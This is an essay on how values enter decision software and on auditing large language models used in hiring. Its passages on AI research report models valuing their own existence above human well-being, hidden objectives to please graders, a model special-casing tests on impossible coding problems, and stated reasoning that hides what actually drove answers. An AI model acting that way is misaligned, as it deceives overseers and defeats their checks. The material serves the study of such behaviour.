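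Minimising the number of wrong classifications in the same data would put the threshold at 31 per cent. Treating both kinds of error as equally bad should in theory put it at 50 per cent, but only if the predicted risks match the real ones exactly. At 6 per cent, the model catches 98 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 39 of every 100 benign tumours. At 31 per cent it catches 88 and wrongly flags 15, and at 50 per cent it catches 76 and wrongly flags 10. A woman with a predicted risk of 20 per cent would be "high risk" in a clinic that uses the 6 per cent threshold and "low risk" in one that uses either of the others.

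Wynants and colleagues add that doctors and patients tend to value these outcomes differently, and that the patients' view ultimately matters more. Professional bodies also disagree about when to treat. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk threshold at which they recommended preventive treatment for heart disease, and a later guideline from a US government task force set a higher one. Software that showed only "treat" or "do not treat" would use one of these thresholds, and a doctor who preferred the other might not know which it used.

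Some hospitals now let clinical teams choose the threshold at which a model raises an alert. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme called PREDICT, in which the team sees how many alerts the model would raise at several thresholds, what share would be correct, and what share of real cases it would catch. A team might accept three alerts for every real case, for instance. The people who choose the threshold can see the value judgement involved, but a nurse who joins the ward a year later sees only the alerts. The threshold also stays the same for a patient who fears unnecessary treatment more than a missed diagnosis.

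### Rankings and weights

Rankings contain a different sort of judgement, about how much each quality should count. Suppose a screener scores applicants out of 100 for skill and for breadth of experience. Applicant A gets 90 for skill and 30 for breadth, and applicant B gets 75 and 80.

With weights of 0.8 for skill and 0.2 for breadth, A scores 72 + 6 = 78 and B scores 60 + 16 = 76, so A comes first. With equal weights, A scores 60 and B scores 77.5, so B comes first. The order changes when the weight on skill is 50/65, or about 0.77. Hallie can therefore choose between them without an exact weight, by deciding whether skill matters more than about three and a third times as much as breadth.

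A list that reads "1. A, 2. B" gives Hallie no reason to ask whether she agrees with how skill was weighed against breadth. Suppose a third applicant, C, scores 70 for skill and 25 for breadth. A and B both score higher on each count, so C comes last under any weights. B ranks below A only because of a judgement about the weights that Hallie may not share. The list shows that B came second and C third, but not this difference in the reasons.

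### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train, read a patient's record and sorted cancer treatments into green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. It ranked them by statistics on disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without the cancer coming back.

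In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) objected that the system ranked treatments for every patient by a single goal, longer life. Some people with terminal cancer want every month they can get, while others would give up some time to avoid another round of chemotherapy. McDougall also worried that nothing in the system encouraged doctors and patients to see the choice as one about values, so they might take the top treatment to be simply the right answer.

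Watson showed doctors alternative treatments, their side effects and links to published studies, so it was not strictly a recommendation-only system, but it did not show why it ranked the treatments as it did. McDougall argues that it is not enough for a patient to bring in her wishes afterwards, when she discusses the list with her doctor, because she then has a smaller role than if her values had shaped the ranking. McDougall instead proposes "value-flexible" design, in which the system ranks treatments by what the individual patient cares about.

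Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied with three objections. The first is that Watson is machine learning, not AI, and calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. The label makes no difference to the argument, since a printed chart that ranked treatments by survival would have the same goal built in.

Another objection is that machine learning is especially good at personalising medicine, so a system like Watson could take a patient's values into account better than an overworked oncologist. But McDougall recommends something close to this. In a short response, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) rejected the label "technoapocalyptic" and said that such systems bring both risks and opportunities.

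Di Nucci's best objection is that Watson gives advice, and the doctor and patient still make the decision. Respect for autonomy requires that patients take part in the decision, but not in compiling the evidence. Human doctors also present patients with ranked options, so the problem is not new. Di Nucci also suggests that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could spoil the advice by making it opaque and no longer purely medical. In DataEthics.eu's *Bioethics professor it is about finding the middle ground*, Di Nucci said yes when asked whether Watson should therefore leave out patients' values. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Watson is well placed to include them.

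The objection fails because Watson ranked treatments instead of reporting only evidence, such as each treatment's survival figures and side effects. Calling one treatment better than another because patients go longer without a relapse assumes that this matters most. McDougall is therefore right that a ranking cannot be purely medical in the sense Di Nucci wants. Di Nucci is right, though, about the danger in the remedy. If a system guessed at a patient's preferences and mixed them into one ranking, her doctor could not tell whether a drug had come fourth because it works poorly or because the system had guessed that she dislikes injections. Both concerns support software that reports outcomes separately and lets the doctor and patient see how their priorities change the order.

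Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, later treated the difference between advice and decision as a matter of degree, ranging from giving Watson very little say to giving it full control over which treatment the doctor recommends. They also examined the usual evidence of Watson's quality, its rate of agreement with human experts. In one early study, agreement ranged from 81 per cent for colon cancer to 96 per cent for lung cancer, but the researchers counted any case where the experts' choice appeared in the green or amber group. Even perfect agreement would not have answered McDougall's objection, because oncologists and Watson could both rank longer survival above what a particular patient wanted.

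Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose value-congruence as a more relevant measure. They borrow it from research on patient decision aids, and it measures how well the treatment a patient ends up with fits her values. Researchers could ask patients about their priorities in advance and compare the choices they make with and without the software. Such a study would detect value conflicts that remained in the final decision, but it would not show whether anyone noticed them.

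### Effects on the user's own standards

Separating advice from decisions protects users' values only if they keep applying their own standards after seeing the advice. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether people do this. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words, some misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. Each person did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. GPT-4 had produced the AI advice beforehand and was right 70 per cent of the time.

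One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had only the exploration tools, an approach called hypothesis-driven support, in which people form their own view and the tools help them test it. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they differed in their criterion, the signal detection measure of how much evidence people want before they say yes.

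| Design | Shift in criterion compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools only | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. Adding exploration tools did not undo this effect. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the recommendation reduced the evidence they needed just as much.

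Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because an evaluation of accuracy alone would miss it. The shift was not clearly harmful here. People were very reluctant to say yes at baseline, with a criterion of 1.16. For someone with a sensitivity of 1.0, moving from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise false alarms from about 5 to 9 per cent, but it would also raise correct detections from about 25 to 37 per cent. The result for hypothesis-driven support is less firm than it may look, since the estimated shift was about half that for a plain recommendation and a larger study might show that it is real.

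The task contained no value conflict either. A "hit" meant finding a theme in a word puzzle, so the study cannot show whether recommendations make people slower to object to an algorithm. It has a more limited relevance to Hallie's threshold of 0.2, which is a standard of evidence that reflects her values. The experiment suggests that a recommendation on the screen can shift such a standard without visibly changing her performance.

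*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a mathematical model of why this might happen. In it, a recommendation informs the user but also becomes the default against which she, and perhaps her boss, will judge her mistakes. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice may expect more trouble if the defendant commits a crime than if there had been no algorithm. Even a user without a boss may measure her losses from the recommendation, and people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains.

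The model adds an extra cost, Δ, to mistakes that go against the recommendation. Suppose that the screener says "reject" and that Hallie would read the file anyway. Her threshold becomes:

p > (C_FP + Δ) / (C_FP + Δ + C_FN)

With penalties of 1 for a wasted reading and 4 for a lost applicant, Hallie's threshold is still 0.2. If overruling the screener adds 3 to the penalty for backing a poor applicant, her threshold rises to (1 + 3)/(1 + 3 + 4), or 0.5, the same as the screener's. She could then see every probability, still believe that a lost applicant is four times as bad as a wasted reading, and reject the same 70 people as before.

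In the model, this extra cost makes people follow recommendations too often and make too little use of their own knowledge. In some cases they would do better with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that an algorithm should sometimes answer "don't know" or withhold its risk score when it is unsure, so that users rely on their own judgement.

This result is theoretical, and most of it assumes that the designer and the user agree about how bad each mistake is. Where they disagree, the designer's idea of an uncertain case may not match the user's. A vendor with a threshold of 0.5 might make no recommendation for applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 but still reject everyone between 0.2 and 0.4, many of whom Hallie would want to consider. Recommendations may also do more than inform users. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright that isolated the effect of recommendations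 on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weighed risks.

### Showing more than the recommendation

The simplest remedy is to show the probabilities. Hallie could then apply her own threshold and find the 70 applicants in the middle. Wynants and colleagues favour this where there is time to talk, as when a doctor advises a couple about their chances of pregnancy. They accept that emergency staff may need fixed risk groups with an action attached to each.

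The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier, naive Bayes, usually ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If a quarter of the applicants whom the screener rates at 0.10 do well, Hallie's threshold of 0.2 will exclude people she would want to see. She also needs to know which target variable the number refers to. Even then, a number may still work as a recommendation, and McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test.

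The equivalent for a ranking is to show the separate scores and what would change the order. The screener could print "B comes first if skill counts for less than 77 per cent" next to A and B. This is manageable for two applicants and two qualities, but with 250 applicants and a dozen qualities there are far too many possible reversals to read, so somebody has to choose which ones to show.

Adjustable weights would let Hallie set the balance herself. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, doubts that this is so simple. People would have to turn their values into numbers, and most don't know in advance which numbers fit. König gives the example of an assistant that searches e-mails for meeting requests. At the same overall accuracy, it can either miss more meetings or raise more false alerts. A user who controls the setting has to choose between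 these, even if only by keeping the default.

König worries that people will learn to see themselves in the terms the software uses, and that companies which already track their users will collect more about them. The second worry applies more to social media feeds than to Hallie, whose settings would describe a vacancy. One of König's own examples gives mixed evidence on the first. In a study by Lee and colleagues, people set rules for sharing out donated food, such as counting a district's poverty twice as much as travel time. Some found it hard to put their values into numbers. Others realised they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and said that giving explicit scores helped them sort out conflicting beliefs.

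Hallie could benefit in the same way if she has never worked out what she means by fair hiring. But some commitments can't be expressed as weights. If she thinks an applicant's sex should make no difference at all, a slider that trades "fairness" against skill misrepresents her view wherever she sets it. Sliders also change only what the vendor chose to make adjustable, which may not include what the model predicts. They can also give false comfort, since König cites a finding that even controls with no effect may make users more satisfied. Hallie could guard against this by checking which names enter and leave the list when she moves a slider.

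Other proposals would help buyers or detect conflicts after the fact. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels*, from HealthManagement.org, describes a label that would report how a medical system behaves on a set of test cases involving values. The label might show that a model's choices match those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients, although an individual patient may disagree with the majority. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends that clinics record and analyse every time a doctor overrules the software, because patterns in these decisions may reveal patient preferences that the model leaves out. Hallie's overrides would be much less informative, since she rarely has a reason to overrule a rejection when she has not seen the person's file.

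Hypothesis-driven support removes the recommendation. Hallie would pick an applicant, form a view, and ask the software for evidence on both sides. She would still apply her own threshold, though the software would determine which evidence she saw. This is slower than receiving a recommendation. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with exploration tools alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. The same difference over 250 applicants would add about 80 minutes, and résumés would probably take much longer than word puzzles. She could save time by using the tool only on the 70 applicants in the middle, but the vendor would have to tell her who they are.

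## Large neural networks whose computation cannot be read

If the screener is a large neural network, Hallie could read all of the probabilities, the training data and the program itself and still not learn how the screener treats career breaks.

### How a network turns a résumé into a number

A neural network is a long chain of simple sums, starting with numbers that describe the input. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the total to other units, often after an adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The last total becomes the output.

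A toy screener can show how this works. It looks at two facts about an applicant, years of relevant experience (E) and months out of work (M), and it has two units, A and B, that feed into a final score:

A = max(0, E − 0.1M)

B = max(0, 0.5E + 0.05M − 3)

score = 0.5A − 0.5B

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a predicted chance of doing the job well.

| Applicant | A | B | Score | Predicted chance |
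|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years' experience, no break | 6.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 6 years' experience, 24 months out | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 years' experience, no break | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2 years' experience, 24 months out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A two-year break takes 1.8 off the experienced applicant's score and 1.0 off the newcomer's. Neither number appears among the weights. Both units contribute to the first penalty, and only A contributes to the second. Hallie could work this out on paper by trying a few cases, but a large language model has billions of weights, and its inputs are fragments of text instead of two labelled facts.

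Developers start with random weights, run the network on past cases and measure how far its outputs are from the right answers. A program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a huge number of times, so nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, then adjust it using examples and ratings of good answers. An employer can then use the model to screen applicants by giving it a job description and a résumé and asking for a yes or a no.

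### Tracing every unit without learning the rule

Creel argues that people can follow every step of a neural network's computation and still lack functional transparency, which is knowledge of the rules that turn its input into output. Someone with the weights and a new image could trace each unit's response through the layers and predict how the network would classify the image. They still would not know why the network got it right, how much each unit contributed, or why another network might classify images differently. They would understand the learning algorithm but not how the procedure it produced reaches its results.

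A full trace lists every cause of one output, but it is an incomplete explanation because it doesn't show how the network would treat other inputs. In the toy screener, if Hallie traced the newcomer with a two-year break, she would see unit B at zero and have no reason to suspect that B also penalises breaks, but only for people with more experience.

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have faced a similar problem. Their software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions the detectors register each second. Creel recounts that a proposal to use deep learning for this sorting alarmed some of them because nobody would be able to reconstruct why the software kept one collision and discarded another. Hallie likewise cannot reconstruct why 235 or more résumés never reach her.

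### What developers specify and what the network learns

Developers write down a training objective, such as predicting as accurately as possible whether a new hire stays for two years. But the network may use anything in the records that helps it predict, such as a career break, a college or a turn of phrase. The criteria it learns are spread across its weights, and no document lists them. The vendor of a hiring network could truthfully say that it never told the network to mark down career breaks, even if the network does.

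The gap is wider when an employer uses a general-purpose language model, because its developers may have had no particular hiring objective in mind. Some researchers have tried to measure what such models favour in general. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is:

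P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. The fit improved as models grew, and for the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems nobody programmed, and report cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being.

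Later work has confirmed the consistency but questioned what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of choices held back for testing, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which a model's apparent consistency depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

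In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. Hallie would therefore learn little about a shortlist by asking the model whether men and women deserve equal treatment, and more by examining its decisions about actual résumés.

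### Hidden bias in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the applicant's name, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the instruction worked, and the four open models they tested showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates.

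The gaps came back when Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. They reached 12 percentage points and appeared in leading commercial models as well as open ones. Whenever a bias emerged, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

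This is the opposite of the pattern in the résumé studies Karlan cites, where male, white-sounding names drew more callbacks. If Hallie checked her shortlist for the familiar bias, she might take a high share of women as proof that the screener was fair. Whether the gap conflicts with her values depends on what she is committed to. It violates a rule that identical résumés should get identical treatment, but a manager who wants to offset past discrimination might accept it.

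Removing names would not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

The reasons the models wrote for their answers did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had another model review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and none of the reasoning mentioned that signal.

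They then tried correcting the bias from inside. While a network processes a text, its units produce long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts signalling one group with those for texts signalling the other, which gave them a direction, u, that roughly tracks race or gender. As the model read each résumé, they moved its activations, v, to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

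v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if one group averages 4 along the direction and the other averages 2, the correction sets every résumé to 3. The rest of the network then receives no difference between the groups along that direction.

The correction brought the gaps in the four open models below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap from college affiliations, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios in which names signalled race. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

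This is good evidence that access to a model's internals can help remove a bias, but weaker evidence that it helps people discover one, because Karvonen and Marks already knew they were looking for race and gender. They could not have built a direction for career breaks unless someone had first suspected that career breaks mattered.

### Audits with access to the inside

Other researchers have tested directly whether auditors can discover what a model favours. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective, which was to please the automated systems that graded its answers, including where those systems were mistaken. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Access therefore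 matters, but the experiment does not show how much the weights themselves helped, because the successful teams could also search the data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, one model slightly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another promoted itself when summarising information. An AI agent made 16 attempts to audit each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

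With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by using a second model to write many varied prompts, without access to the tested model's internals. Tools that read or altered the tested model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models where they helped most, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on some harder models.

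Two of the cases show why. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation. A tool that breaks activations down into labelled features pointed to AI policy, and the agent then succeeded 8 times. With two of the outside tools, it succeeded 15 times each. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The same tool found features related to programming contests, but the agent did not make the connection and asked general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the tool itself, but that this may change as agents become more capable.

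A third study comes closer to Hallie's problem because it examines which facts about a case drive a decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 small language models that followed known rules, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each rule depended on one to four of the facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, which it could get about half right by guessing. Some models gave true reasons for their decisions, some gave none, and some gave false ones.

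| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Whatever reasons the model gave when prompted | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The best internal tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

True reasons from the model helped more than any internal tool, while false reasons were slightly worse than none. The best internal tool, which estimates how much each input pushes the output towards yes or no, helped about equally whether the model gave true reasons, false reasons or none. It was better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the exact rule, but that would often be enough for Hallie to see a conflict. Most of the other internal tools added almost nothing. When a rule used four facts and the model gave no reasons, every method's accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. Decisions about real résumés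 may depend on many more than four facts.

These results may understate what the tools can do. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that building a test model can damage its general abilities. They rebuilt 80 of the *Pando* models with less damage, and one internal tool improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. They saw a similar pattern in new medical models with built-in biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. But researchers planted all these biases deliberately, and a bias that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find.

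### Asking the model for its reasons

Unlike the algorithms Karlan had in mind, a language model will give Hallie reasons for rejecting any applicant she names. These reasons help her only if they are faithful, meaning they match what influenced the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions information that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that an expert favours answer C, or what looked like an answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

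*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same design on 12 open models and found higher rates of mentioning the hint, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent in this study. Young used blunter hints, which were probably easier to mention. The rates also depend on the judging method, as two automated methods gave averages of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent for the same responses. Models mentioned a hint about their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5 per cent) and one that came from unauthorised access to the answer key most often (79.4 per cent).

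Young also compared the drafts that these models write before answering with their final answers. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the drafts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, although final answers may be too short to mention everything. Either way, a manager who sees only the final answer would miss most of these signs.

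In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions that arise without artificial hints, such as a hint about the answer to an exam question. One language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. The method then creates two versions of each application, one that emphasizes an attribute and one that downplays it, and gives both to the model under test.

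Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés, each in a female and a male version. It accepts only the female version of 70 résumés and only the male version of 30, and makes the same decision on both versions of the rest. Women then have an advantage of (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. If gender made no difference, the 100 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a 70–30 split would be very unlikely. Arcuschin and colleagues call this a hidden bias if the model's reasons also cite gender in no more than 30 per cent of the changed cases.

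The researchers tested seven models from 2025. In the hiring task, five had a hidden bias towards women and five had one towards applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. These biases were mostly 3 to 5 points. One model favoured Spanish speakers, although the job did not ask for Spanish. In the loan task, some models favoured applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others, but its explanations cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, one explanation described the applicant's debt as a decisive problem and the other described it as outweighed by good credit. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it sensible.

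The models' responses differed in how much they revealed. One concept related to race appeared in 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5 per cent of Grok 4.1 Fast's. Grok's decisions could still be biased, but its user would have a better chance of noticing the bias.

The method can only test attributes that the first model proposes, so it can miss some value conflicts. It also leaves users to decide whether an influence is objectionable, and they may disagree. A bank that values careful paperwork might be happy to favour formal writing, while a loan officer who wants to help recent immigrants would not.

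### How stated reasons can still help

None of this makes stated reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models cases about health, business and ethics, then asked other language models to predict each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

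gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations reduced prediction errors by 11 to 37 per cent. Raising accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, would cut errors by about a third. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations also improved people's predictions.

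These findings are compatible with hidden bias. Suppose a screener bases 96 per cent of its decisions on relevant skills and the other 4 per cent on the applicant's name. Explanations that correctly described its use of skills but omitted names would still make it much more predictable. Hallie might reasonably trust the explanations more after seeing how often they were right, and people in the second study became more confident when they had explanations. That confidence could make her less likely to look for decisions based on names.

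Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma about a vehicle that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. A user who shared the stated principle would have seen no conflict in the first answer, because only the second showed that the sex of the victims mattered.

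Most of the misleading explanations were less dramatic. In an income-prediction task, explanations were most likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, while changes in sex or race made no difference. Mayne and colleagues infer that the main problem is that models describe poorly how they use the most relevant facts, and that concealing social bias is a smaller part of it.

Training may make models' reports of their own preferences more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave two models random preferences, such as how much ceiling height should count against floor space when choosing a flat. They used each model's choices to estimate the weights it applied, then compared these with the weights it reported. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate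 reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not given them. If this works for hiring, Hallie might one day be able to learn from a screener roughly how much a career break counts. But the study tested choices between products and services, and ordinary developers may have less reason than researchers to train a model to report an embarrassing weight.

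### The comparison with human advisers

People also misreport their reasons. *Telling more than we can know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. But Plunkett and colleagues note that some later studies find people can report the weights behind their choices quite well, with a correlation of about 0.80 in the best case.

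John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics often apply a double standard. They consider it unfair to demand that an algorithm's inner workings be explained when nobody expects a judge or a doctor to describe what happened in their neurons. They think both people and algorithms should offer the kind of reasons people ordinarily give one another.

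This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Hallie must understand every weight in the screener, since she never understood her assistant in that much detail. It is a weaker answer to the worry about faithfulness, because ordinary reasons help her only when they are true. Her assistant's remark about the "right kind of people" exposed the prejudice, but Karvonen and Marks found no such slips in the reasons they searched.

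Karlan replies that people can hold human advisers to account. Hallie can warn her assistant, watch for improvement and dismiss them if nothing changes, and a rejected applicant may be able to take the company to court. The assistant therefore has something to lose by lying, while a language model does not. The model's vendor might, if contracts or laws made the vendor responsible for the model's behaviour.

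Accountability works best against deliberate dishonesty. An assistant who sincerely believes they judge everyone on merit can still pass on a biased list, and the threat of dismissal will not help them see the bias. An algorithm is easier to test, because someone can give it the same résumé twice with one detail changed, whereas a human assistant would probably recognise the second copy. But a biased model can also affect more people than a prejudiced assistant in one office, because many companies may use it. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even a shift of 3 to 5 points could then change tens of thousands of decisions.

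So the double-standard argument does not settle whether Hallie should prefer the assistant or the model. The assistant is safer if she fears a prejudice that her adviser would admit to under questioning. But if the adviser cannot report the prejudice, she may learn more from repeated tests of a model than from any conversation.

### What an ordinary user can learn from the inside

Hallie could use almost none of the internal tools herself. They require technical skill, computing time and the model's weights, which many companies withhold. Her vendor may not have the weights either, if it built the screener on a commercial model accessed over the internet. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in commercial models but applied their correction only to open ones.

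A vendor that runs an open model could do more for Hallie. It could choose an attribute, measure how much it shifts decisions, apply a correction and measure again. Without understanding activations, Hallie could read a report that career breaks had lowered the interview rate by 6 points before the correction and by 1 point after it. But she would need some reason to trust the vendor's figures, and someone would have had to think of testing for career breaks.

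Current methods cannot give Hallie a complete list of what the model favours, or show that nothing on such a list would trouble her. In *AuditBench*, each model had one planted behaviour to find, and even with the best tool the auditor was wrong in 42 per cent of attempts. The auditor had ten guesses, which the researchers could check because they knew the right answer. If an auditor brought Hallie ten suspicions about her screener, she would have to work out for herself which of them, if any, were true.

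## Explained black boxes and interpretable models

Since nobody can yet list everything a large network favours, Hallie could ask her vendor either to keep the network and add post-hoc explanations, which a second program produces after each output, or to replace it with an interpretable model, which people can follow from input to output. Karlan thinks the interpretable model would protect authenticity better, because a second program adds its own uncertainty. But he says interpretable models perform much worse than many of the best opaque ones, so people will often have to settle for post-hoc explanations.

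### How LIME explains a single output

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is one of the best-known explanation methods. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to need only a model's outputs, so it works with any model. They reasoned that even a complicated model may behave simply around one case, just as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres.

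1. Start with one case, such as a rejected résumé, and make many altered copies of it. For a text, LIME removes words at random, and for an image it greys out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features.
5. Read off the coefficients, which show how much each feature pushed the output up or down.

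The simple model g is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

total error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the original model's output for the copy z, and D(z) is the distance between that copy and the original case. A small σ means that only very similar copies count. LIME also limits the number of features in g, for example to ten, so that people can read the result.

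The toy screener, which scored applicants on years of experience (E) and months out of work (M), shows how this can succeed or fail. An applicant with six years' experience and 24 months out of work scored 1.2. For similar applicants, the score works out as:

score = 1.5 + 0.25E − 0.075M

With enough similar copies, LIME would recover these coefficients. Hallie could then see that each month out of work subtracts 0.075 points and that 24 months subtract 1.8, which is the true penalty.

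The newcomer with two years' experience and the same break scored 0, and would also have scored 0 with a break of 20 or 28 months. If LIME used only copies within four months of the original, the coefficient for career breaks would be zero. Hallie would conclude that the break made no difference, although the applicant's predicted chance would have been 73 per cent without it instead of 50. The explanation therefore depends on σ, a setting she may not know exists. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty.

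Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not show why, because the tone covers the whole picture. A model may also behave so irregularly around a case that no simple sum fits its behaviour there, though LIME can measure how well the sum fits and report this to the user.

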